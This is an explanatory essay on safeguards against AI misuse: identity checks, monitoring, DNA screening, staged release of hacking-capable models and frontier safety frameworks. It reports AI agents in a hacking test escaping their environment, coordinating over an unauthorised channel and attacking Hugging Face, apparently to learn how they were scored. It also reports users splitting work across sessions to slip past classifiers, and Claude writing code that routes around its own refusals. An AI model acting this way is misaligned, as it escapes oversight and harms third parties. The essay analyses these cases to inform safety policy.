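A company can use identity checks to learn who is paying, where they are and whether they belong to a recognised institution, and can then give trusted users more access than others. But customers can lie, and even those who are honest about who they are may misuse the answers. Anthropic found a researcher planning experiments to adapt a highly lethal bird flu virus to mammals. The researcher worked in a credible institutional setting, but had used an American server to hide that they were in a country where Anthropic does not offer its service.

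Criminals can also use somebody else's account. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took AI access keys from companies they had broken into. One suspected affiliate used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An identity check on the account would have shown that it belonged to a genuine business.

Monitoring also gives investigators an account's history, so they can connect requests that seem harmless individually. Anthropic's analysis of cyber misuse drew on 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated safeguards or its investigators identified them. That total does not show how much misuse the company missed. Some patterns are hard to recognise even with the whole history. One Russian buyer used Claude to obtain goods with military uses through intermediaries, and nearly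 every request was a price enquiry, a tender document or a search for suppliers.

Monitoring also fails if the company has no record to examine. Some business customers get a service with zero data retention, so the provider does not keep the content of their requests. The chikungunya application came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, in countries where Anthropic does not operate. The platform used a zero-retention service to hide the scientists' requests.

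Anthropic banned the accounts behind this platform, helped take down the networks that carried its traffic, and notified the authorities and other AI companies. The operator returned within days and was using subscriptions under new names within weeks. The platform then began sending biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. Its developers wrote a test to check that prompts Claude would normally reject did not reach it. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the developers had described it as a way to reduce excessive refusals.

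### The Yemen case

The same report describes a cell in northern Yemen that used Claude to develop guided weapons. Associated Press' *Users in Houthi-Held Yemen Tried to Develop Advanced Weapons With AI* (2026) notes that Iran-backed Houthi rebels control the area. The National's headline, *How Yemeni rebels used Anthropic's AI software* (2026), attributes the work to the rebels, but Anthropic's account gives the cell's location and does not name an organisation.

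The cell had three projects: a guided rocket with a flight computer of the kind found in phones, a ballistic missile meant to travel more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glider. Its members already had hardware and some expertise, and they used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in place of software engineers. One copy of the agent wrote guidance and control code, another did research, and a third reviewed the first one's work.

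Claude's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The users hid what the software was for and divided the work among sessions so that no single session revealed the whole plan. The software's purpose would have been hard to detect from any one session, since much of the software that steadies a rocket also steadies a civilian drone. The cell eventually test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours its members asked Claude to help find out why.

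Anthropic found the activity through an internal investigation, banned the accounts and shared information with governments and other companies. It has no evidence that the cell fielded a working weapon. But it banned the accounts after the test, and by then the cell had built simulation software that runs offline without Claude.

The guardrails probably slowed the cell, but how much difference they made is hard to judge, because Anthropic saw only part of the programme and a rocket can fail for many reasons. The case is also a poor test of the classifiers in the table, because Anthropic trained them on other kinds of weapon. The company has since introduced classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development.

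### Models outside the company's control

The company runs classifiers and identity checks and keeps account records on its own computers, so these safeguards do not apply to someone who downloads an open-weight model. Trained refusals come with the weights, but the user can remove them by fine-tuning.

A company's guardrails also have no effect on a finished product that runs elsewhere. A consultant, probably working with Mali's state intelligence service, used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. At the consultant's request, the tool that compiles a dossier on any phone number does not check for a warrant. Anthropic's ban ended the consultant's use of Claude, but the surveillance system could keep running because it uses local computers and a local language model.

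Guardrails on a private model are still useful if the unguarded alternatives are much less capable. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but Anthropic's classifiers restricted that work to two of its weakest models. The company estimates that these models gave mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design, far less than a stronger model would have given. Such guardrails become less useful as open-weight models improve.

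### Screening DNA orders

When guardrails on the model fail, DNA suppliers can still screen orders. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes the usual procedure, in which the supplier compares the ordered sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks the customer, and then fills, delays or rejects the order. Screening mainly burdens DNA suppliers, so AI developers and their other customers lose very little.

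Many large suppliers of synthetic nucleic acids already screen orders voluntarily. Gammack, writing as a supplier in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, wants the government to make screening compulsory. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a competitor that skips it may win the sale. In June, FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) announced an open letter supporting compulsory screening, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI.

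American policy now requires synthetic DNA screening in some cases. A 2024 framework made screening a condition of federal research funding but relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves. The White House replaced it on 5 November 2026 with a stricter policy, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, summarises in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026). It requires anyone who receives federal money for life sciences to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers.

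Those suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders, keep records for at least eight years and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will test the screening software. New benchtop machines must run only jobs that approved software has authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

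Screening software also has to recognise dangerous sequences that differ from known ones. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and colleagues used AI to redesign the toxin ricin and sent the sequences to four DNA companies. Nearly all the sequences passed screening, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. The full study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), published in *Science*, found that thousands of redesigned sequences went undetected. It tested more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*.

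The researchers and the companies then updated the software. In a second trial it caught 97 per cent of the most dangerous sequences, GlobalSpec reported. This is a large improvement on the ricin trial, although the two trials used different sets of sequences. The tests took place on computers, and nobody showed that the redesigned proteins would work. A 3 per cent miss rate is also less worrying here than it would be for a chatbot, because every order costs money and a flagged order lets investigators look into the customer.

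Many orders will not be covered by the new policy. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, describes objections from several American experts. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomes the policy but points out that someone could assemble a dangerous sequence from short pieces bought from different suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the policy leaves out benchtop machines already in use, and that researchers can alter DNA without ordering a new sequence. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will have the money for all its new duties.

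The policy's largest gap is probably that it does not cover privately funded buyers. Suppliers that also serve federal grantees may decide to screen every order, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. Two bills before Congress, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, could close this gap. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to combine them into one law that covers every supplier selling to American or foreign customers.

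American law will not bind every foreign supplier either. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, notes that the European Commission has included screening in its proposed biotechnology legislation. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) argues that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep their access to the American market. But about 34 per cent of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, and some of them may have few American customers to lose.

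## Staged deployment: who gets access first

A developer that is unsure of its guardrails can limit who uses a new model while it finds out how well they work. Staged deployment means releasing a model to successively wider groups, with checks between the stages. At each check the developer decides whether to widen access, wait or pull back. Developers stage releases in four main ways, and often use several at once:

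- By model size: the developer publishes a small, weak version first and larger ones later.
- By user group: a few vetted organisations get the model before the public does.
- By permitted function: anyone can use the model, but only some people can use it for tasks such as writing attack code.
- By time: the developer holds something back for a set period so that others can prepare. Security researchers already do this with individual software flaws, which by convention they publish 90 days after discovery.

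### From GPT-2 to structured access

OpenAI made the practice well known in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. The company feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations, so it published a version with 124 million weights and held back the full model, which had 1.5 billion. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. During those months, it let some outside researchers study the versions it had not yet published.

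OpenAI did not fully control this timetable. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, published their own copy of the full-size model, which they estimated cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. Little harm followed, so the GPT-2 case is almost no evidence about whether staging prevents misuse. It does show that a developer's schedule matters only until someone else releases an equivalent model.

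OpenAI also could not recall any version of GPT-2 after publishing its weights. In *Structured access* (2022), Toby Shevlane proposed that developers keep the model and let people use it through an interface that limits what they can do with it and how far they can alter or copy it. The developer can then give a safety researcher deeper access than an ordinary customer, and can change these permissions later. Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, with gradual release, hosted access, programming interfaces and downloads in between. More open release lets more outsiders study a model and build on it, but gives the developer less control over misuse.

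### Claude Mythos Preview

The most prominent restricted release so far began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic judged that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

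Partners could use the model for defensive work, such as searching their own code for flaws and testing their systems with mock attacks. They agreed to share what they learned as far as they could. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million of output. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

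By the launch, maintainers had fixed several of the flaws the model found. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. In the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control.

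On 2 June 2026, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet security requirements before it got the model. This is sensible because a thief who breaks into a partner's systems could use its access to the model.

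### Fable and Mythos

A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of the restricted model for the general public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that in less than three months the company had gone from letting a handful of organisations use such a model to selling a public version. As recently as the June expansion notice, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards robust enough for a general release.

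One likely explanation is that Anthropic gave up precision. Safeguards that accurately separate attack from defence are hard to build. Fable 5 instead blocked dual-use security work in general, including much that defenders need. Anthropic sold the less restricted version, Mythos 5, only to vetted partners.

Anthropic has kept this division since. In September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Fable 5.1 went on general sale while Mythos 5.1 stayed with vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed in November and, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, are the same underlying model. If a classifier flags a Fable user's request, an older model answers it (Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, Opus 5 for biology). Mythos users can get the newer model's answer.

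The public version has become less restrictive. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, including about 60 per cent fewer in cybersecurity and 40 per cent fewer in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, most of the requests that Fable 5.2 no longer blocks are harmless.

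Anthropic has also widened access to the restricted model. Security professionals apply for looser safeguards through its Cyber Verification Program. In October, Anthropic divided the program into three tiers and moved the Glasswing members into one called Specialized Access. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the price of Mythos Preview.

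Many more people can now benefit from Claude Mythos 5 without being able to give it instructions. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic argued that the greatest danger comes from direct access, because a malicious user can steer the model. A company can instead scan its own code with a product built on the model, which returns a list of flaws and suggested repairs. The company never writes a prompt, so it cannot ask for an attack program. The list would still be useful to an attacker who had obtained another company's code, so the product has to check who owns the code it scans.

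Anthropic normally keeps data from users of Mythos, the restricted model, for 30 days to look for misuse. However, some verified security customers can keep an existing zero-retention arrangement until Anthropic finishes a system that monitors data on the customer's own servers. The platform that hid scientists' biology requests also used a zero-retention service. Vetted security firms are probably much safer customers, but if the vetting fails, investigators will have less data to examine.

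A government can also change who gets access. After the June launch, the US government used export-control powers to order Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic later restored access to Fable 5, and restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations once the government approved.

### Astra and the Daybreak programme

OpenAI adopted a similar arrangement for GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in its safety rules. With suitable tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the public would get the model without its most advanced cyber functions, which OpenAI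 reserved for a small group of testing organisations. OpenAI declined to name them, according to Fortune (2026), and said it would widen access once it was confident that the benefits for defence outweighed the risk of misuse.

The wider access comes through Daybreak, OpenAI's two-tier programme for approved defenders. Daybreak Blue offers general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, such as reviewing code, analysing malicious software and checking fixes. Daybreak Red offers models trained specially for security work, which customers can use to develop attacks on systems they have permission to test. Applicants to either tier must prove their identity, secure their accounts, accept monitoring and make legal declarations about their work.

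The two tiers differ greatly in how much they help with advanced attacks. Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* reports an OpenAI test of requests for advanced attack techniques, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws together. The general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of the requests for the public and 2 per cent for Daybreak Blue users. The specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only in Daybreak Red, completed 95 per cent. A Blue user who needs to prove that a flaw is exploitable is therefore hardly better off than a member of the public. Blue may help more with ordinary defensive work, which this test did not cover.

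On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security research, to selected Daybreak Red customers. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated high severity. They also developed working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI will extend access to all approved Red customers over the following weeks.

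### The argument for a head start

Releasing a hacking tool to defenders first makes sense if three things are true:

- Defenders get the ability before attackers do.
- They use it to repair flaws before attackers catch up.
- No rival releases an equivalent to everyone in the meantime.

The length of the head start depends heavily on how soon open-weight models catch up, because their developers cannot vet users. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models lag the best closed ones by about four months. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, puts the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months. If that lag holds for Mythos Preview, open-weight models would match it on cyber tasks between early August and early November 2026. Defenders should therefore already allow for attackers having a model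 as capable as Mythos Preview.

How much can defenders repair in such a short time? Suppose they repair half of the remaining flaws every two months. This rate is an assumption for the sake of the example. After two months half the flaws remain, and after four months a quarter, so a four-month head start repairs 75 per cent. A seven-month head start repairs about 91 per cent. In general, if repairing half of what remains takes *h* months, the share repaired after *t* months is 1 − 2^(−*t*/*h*). Slower repair makes a large difference:

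| Assumed time to repair half the remaining flaws | Repaired in a 4-month head start | Repaired in a 7-month head start |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 75% | 91% |
| 4 months | 50% | 70% |
| 6 months | 37% | 55% |

Even in the top row, defenders are less safe than they appear, because an attacker may need only one flaw. Suppose a hospital's network has five serious flaws, any of which would let an attacker in, and each has an independent 75 per cent chance of being repaired in time. The chance that all five are repaired is about 24 per cent. If each flaw's chance is 91 per cent, that rises to about 63 per cent. The last few months of a head start therefore protect this hospital more than the rise from 75 to 91 per cent would suggest.

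### How quickly defenders repair flaws

The best public evidence on repair comes from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of 22 May, which covers the project's first six weeks. About 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Anthropic separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 flaws in them as high or critical in severity. Outside security firms, and occasionally Anthropic, checked 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were in fact high or critical.

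Repairs lagged far behind discovery. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75, or 14 per cent. It had another 827 confirmed flaws still to report. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers already struggling with a flood of poor AI-written bug reports, asked it to slow down.

These figures don't show which row of the table is right, because maintainers had only just received many of the reports and some may have repaired flaws without announcing it. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. That would be fast enough for the top row if maintainers could start on every flaw at once, but they can't, because people have to check each report and design each repair. If checking and reporting take up the first month of a four-month head start, maintainers would fix only 65 per cent of the flaws even at the fast repair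 rate.

A well-staffed software company can repair its own code much faster than a volunteer project can, although the company may depend on the volunteers' code. In the first three weeks of Anthropic's scanning product, customers used a publicly available model, Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Mozilla repaired 271 in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model.

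A patch protects only the people who install it. Hospitals and factories often run old software for years because an update might break something, and a published patch shows attackers where the flaw is. Finding flaws faster can therefore make these users less safe for a while. To shorten that period, software makers need to make updates easier to install, and network operators need to test them more quickly.

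The calculation treats the flaws as a fixed stock, but each stronger model finds some that the last one missed. According to Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead, quoted in Help Net Security, each round of work with Claude has left fewer and subtler bugs in Firefox. Even so, Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's rate of discovery, and OpenAI's model found its 81 Firefox flaws after months of this hardening. Defenders will probably never find every flaw, but they may not need to, because an attacker whose model is only as good as last spring's will have the most trouble with software that defenders scanned last spring.

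### Whether attackers and rivals wait

Restricted access gives defenders a real lead only on the hardest problems. Anthropic says many publicly available models can find large numbers of flaws, though they miss the subtlest ones and are worse at exploiting what they find. Criminals were using such models before Mythos Preview existed. They could also gain access to a restricted model by stealing a vetted customer's access key, as suspected members of ShinyHunters stole keys to ordinary accounts.

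The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* cites a TechCrunch report that some security researchers feel disadvantaged by the limits on Daybreak Blue, because attackers can use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. OpenAI's figure of 2 per cent lends this some support. The complaint will become stronger as open-weight models improve, since limiting a defender's tool achieves little once attackers have something as good.

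In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within six to twelve months. OpenAI, Anthropic's nearest known rival, designated Astra as Critical only three months later, but so far it has also restricted its model's most dangerous functions. Anthropic's published results put GPT-6 Cyber at 61 per cent on one cyber benchmark and Mythos 5.1 at 61.7 per cent, but direct comparison is difficult because each company's score comes from different tasks.

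The caution of two companies is weak evidence that the next ten will be careful. An open-weight developer that reached the same level could end the head start in a day by publishing its model, as the Brown students did with GPT-2, and it would have commercial reasons to do so. A restricted release therefore gives defenders a limited amount of time, and nobody can know in advance how much. It makes the most sense when defenders are ready to start on the first day, and the least when the developer spends the first months deciding whom to admit.

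An attacker with a comparable model would not need a large budget. OpenAI's Linux search cost $1.2 million and found 948 potential issues, or about $1,270 each, according to a TechCrunch figure cited by The Vanguard USA. That cost includes preparing patches, which an attacker can skip. The Vanguard USA also repeats a claim that all the flaws OpenAI found were patched, but International Business Times Australia says only that OpenAI disclosed 304 critical findings with proposed patches. Maintainers must still accept a proposed patch, and users must install it.

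The argument is much weaker for biology, although Anthropic stages access to biological functions as well. A programmer can fix a flaw in two weeks and send the fix to a billion devices, but nobody can update people's immunity that way. A four-month lead may give a vaccine laboratory a promising candidate but rarely an approved vaccine. Vetted access can still let vaccine researchers work while keeping novices out, but only for as long as the restriction lasts. Developers have less reason to plan a general release after a fixed period when a hazard has no quick fix.

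### Who has to wait

Any order of access leaves some organisations unprotected for longer. The launch partners for Mythos Preview were mostly very large American technology companies. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency later got access. When the US government relaxed its export controls, the organisations that regained access to Mythos 5 were American. A hospital in Nairobi or a small bank in Ohio may be just as exposed as JPMorganChase and less able to recover from an attack.

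Who gets access first also affects competition. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also compete on access to models. A small firm outside the programme could lose customers to a large one inside it, even if the small firm has better staff. The AI companies also sell their own security products, which gives them a reason to favour partners over competitors.

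The best reply is that many of the early partners maintain software that almost everyone uses. If the Linux Foundation's developers repair the kernel, a hospital in Nairobi can install the same patch as a bank in New York, and so can a hospital in a country that the US government considers hostile. An AI developer that can safely admit only 50 organisations would therefore protect more people by choosing the maintainers of common software than by choosing at random. This justifies giving Linux maintainers priority, but it is a much weaker reason to give early access to a bank that is mainly checking its own systems. Giving maintainers priority also does not help organisations whose vulnerable software was written only for them.

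Money can shorten the wait for some of these. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months, starting in the United States, for water and electricity operators, local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. Anthropic has a $35 million fund for open-source security. But The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* reports that OpenAI's commitment is made up of credits, model access, training and technical support, not cash. A water utility with no security staff cannot do much with a list of 400 flaws. It might gain more from a shared team that installs the repairs, or from a security supplier whose products already include the model.

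These measures make the order less unfair, but private companies still decide it. A company could at least publish its criteria, answer applications within a fixed time and let rejected applicants appeal. OpenAI's refusal to name Astra's first testers makes outside scrutiny harder, though secrecy may protect them from attackers seeking access to the model. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body, with members from government and industry, could eventually take over this kind of security work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should be able to block a dangerous release, with protection against political favouritism. He is right to ask for that protection, because a government that controls the order of access could use that power to reward its friends.

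## Conditions that must be met before training or release

A government or company that wants to hold back dangerous models has to decide in advance what would make it do so. Most frontier developers use an if-then rule. If a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, the developer must put certain safeguards in place before its next step, which might be a public release, wider use inside the company or further training. For example, a developer might decide that a model able to guide a novice through making a known pathogen needs classifiers that block nearly all requests for such help before any outsider gets access. The rule is selective because models below the threshold can go ahead without these safeguards.

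*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a complete rule contains. The developer first states its risk tolerance, the greatest probability and severity of harm it will accept. It then chooses one measure of danger, such as a test score, and one of how well its safeguards work, such as the share of attacks they block. Once the danger measure reaches a set threshold, the safeguard measure must meet its own threshold. The developer should explain why this keeps the remaining risk within its tolerance, and should commit to pausing if the safeguards fall short.

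Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer will accept a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that its model enables a major attack, and that the chance without safeguards would be 1 in 20. If the risk falls in proportion to the attempts blocked, the safeguards must stop 98 per cent of attempts. If a stronger model raised the risk without safeguards to 1 in 5, they would have to stop 99.5 per cent. Nobody can estimate such risks this precisely yet, but a developer that doesn't state how much risk it will accept can declare almost any safeguard sufficient.

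### GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds. A model that reaches the High level needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a model that reaches the Critical level also needs them during development. A Critical rating therefore limits what OpenAI's own staff may do with a model.

OpenAI began treating its models as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, when it gave GPT-5.3-Codex that rating as a precaution. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for its unreleased model Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reported that the company had paused internal work on Astra wherever it did not meet stronger controls. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began the restricted release two days later.

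The rule clearly had some effect, since OpenAI interrupted its work while the evidence was still uncertain and later limited what the public version could do. OpenAI still released the model despite its Critical rating, because the threshold requires safeguards and OpenAI judged that it had them. OpenAI wrote the threshold, rated the model and chose the release date, and no American law required it to get anyone else's approval for any of these decisions.

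### What companies have promised

Companies publish their if-then rules in documents called frontier safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks that developers published after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best commitment on each criterion from across the twelve frameworks would score 54 per cent.

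| Part of the framework | Median score | Score if a company copied the best commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The last column suggests that governance would be the easiest part to improve. Companies can copy governance arrangements from one another and from older industries, but good methods for analysing AI risks may not exist yet.

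Some of the gaps affect the if-then rule directly. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining its risk tolerance, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable definition. Most companies scored near zero on looking for dangers outside the familiar categories of weapons and hacking. Their plans for a model that escapes its operators' control mostly described research they hoped to do. Several frameworks measured risk relative to competitors. If each company relaxes its safeguards because another has, standards can fall across the industry without any company choosing that result.

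The frameworks also leave a lot to managers' discretion, who "may consider" a pause or will act "as appropriate". It is often unclear who makes the final decision. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was also zero.

These scores measure written promises, so a company might behave better or worse than its score suggests. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in an industry with little experience of risk management. The frameworks have also changed since they were scored, sometimes for the worse. In February 2026 Anthropic, which had the highest score, dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

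### The Hugging Face incident

A release rule, however good, would not have prevented one of the most serious AI accidents of 2026, because it happened during testing. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack, in an environment it believed was isolated. Agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

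METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel that OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that Anthropic has disclosed similar incidents.

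The harm happened during a test meant to show how dangerous the agents were, so safeguards added after the result would have come too late. A strict if-then rule is circular here, because the developer needs the test result to choose safeguards but can't run the test safely without having some in place.

Before testing a model that might be Critical, a developer could apply the precautions for a Critical model, as OpenAI partly did with Astra in August, and keep them in place until the test is over. It could monitor what the agents send one another, make sure that someone can stop them all at once, and have human attackers look for ways out of the test environment. Stelling and colleagues recommend safety margins in thresholds for the related reason that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly.

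Some conditions have to apply before training starts, because the weights exist as soon as it begins and a thief could copy them long before any release. Anthropic has moved the start of pre-training on its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, partly to protect the weights better, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Conditions on training and internal use do not limit people who use existing models, but they delay the next model and can slow safety researchers who need access to the current one.

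### Safety cases

OpenAI has proposed using safety cases, which are common in other hazardous industries. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system poses an acceptable risk in a particular use. It requires the developer to give reasons to believe that the next step is safe, whereas a simple threshold rule lets the developer proceed unless a test reveals a danger.

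Stelling and colleagues describe three kinds of argument that developers usually make. An inability argument is that the model cannot do the harmful thing. This works for weak models, but developers cannot use it for the hacking ability of a model rated Critical. A control argument is that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model could cause it and tried to. An alignment argument is that the model is unlikely to try. This is difficult to prove, because a model may behave well only when it detects a test, or may hide what it can do.

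A control argument for OpenAI's July test would have depended on the claim that the agents could not communicate freely or reach outside systems. Writing this down would have given a reviewer a specific claim to challenge before the test began, though it would not have made the claim true.

Test results can only partly support such an argument. If an agent misbehaves with probability *p* in each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a fault that occurs once in 1,000 runs, a test of 300 runs has only a 26 per cent chance of revealing it. If a company then runs 1,200 agents once each, the chance that at least one misbehaves is about 70 per cent. The July agents were not independent, because they exchanged messages and one agent's discovery could spread to hundreds of others. A good safety case therefore has to explain why the system would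 remain safe if a rare fault occurred.

Someone also has to decide whether the argument is good enough. In June, OpenAI proposed a broad set of rules for frontier AI. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, found that the proposal specified in detail how federal law should override state law, but was much vaguer about how to measure dangers, where to set thresholds and which institutions would assess the models. Everything else in the proposal depended on these.

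### Who should decide

The developer knows more about its model than anyone else, which is a good reason to let it decide, but it also has a strong incentive to go ahead too early, because it gets the revenue from a release and does not pay for all of the possible harm. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a three-month delay would cost a company $5 billion, and that releasing at once carries a 1 in 100 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of the disaster to society is $10 billion, more than the cost of the delay, so the company should wait. But a company worth $300 billion cannot lose more than that, so its own expected loss is $3 billion. That is less than the cost of the delay, and a purely commercial manager would release the model.

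An outside auditor should not share in the profits from the release, but can usually only report and may depend on the developer for fees and access. A regulator can refuse permission, but officials, unlike companies, are biased towards delay, because the public will blame them for a disaster they allowed but will seldom notice a useful product they delayed. The companies they supervise may also gain too much influence over them.

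In his June essay, Amodei proposed combining auditors with a regulator modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. He had previously supported only transparency laws, because rules written before the dangers were clear might have missed them. He now thinks the dangers are clear enough for binding rules.

A qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block a model or reverse its release only if the results showed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas. Developers would also have to protect their model weights and report serious incidents promptly.

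Amodei's company published a more detailed framework for federal legislation alongside the essay. It would require developers to publish regular reports on the overall risk they pose, in addition to the test results and safety frameworks that California and New York already require. It would override state laws only on the safety functions it covers.

Aviation is a useful comparison, but inspecting an aircraft is much easier than evaluating an AI model. Engineers can test a wing against the loads they know it must bear, while AI evaluators have no agreed equivalent. An aircraft will also be much the same a year after approval, whereas a customer can make an approved model more dangerous by connecting it to new tools. Approvals would therefore need regular review, which is one reason the power to reverse a release matters.

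In aviation, a manufacturer also needs special permission to fly an experimental aircraft, even without passengers, because it could crash on someone's house. The nearest equivalent in AI is a permit for hazardous internal tests, which the June proposal lacked. The proposal's power to block covered only deployment, so it would not have applied to the July tests at OpenAI.

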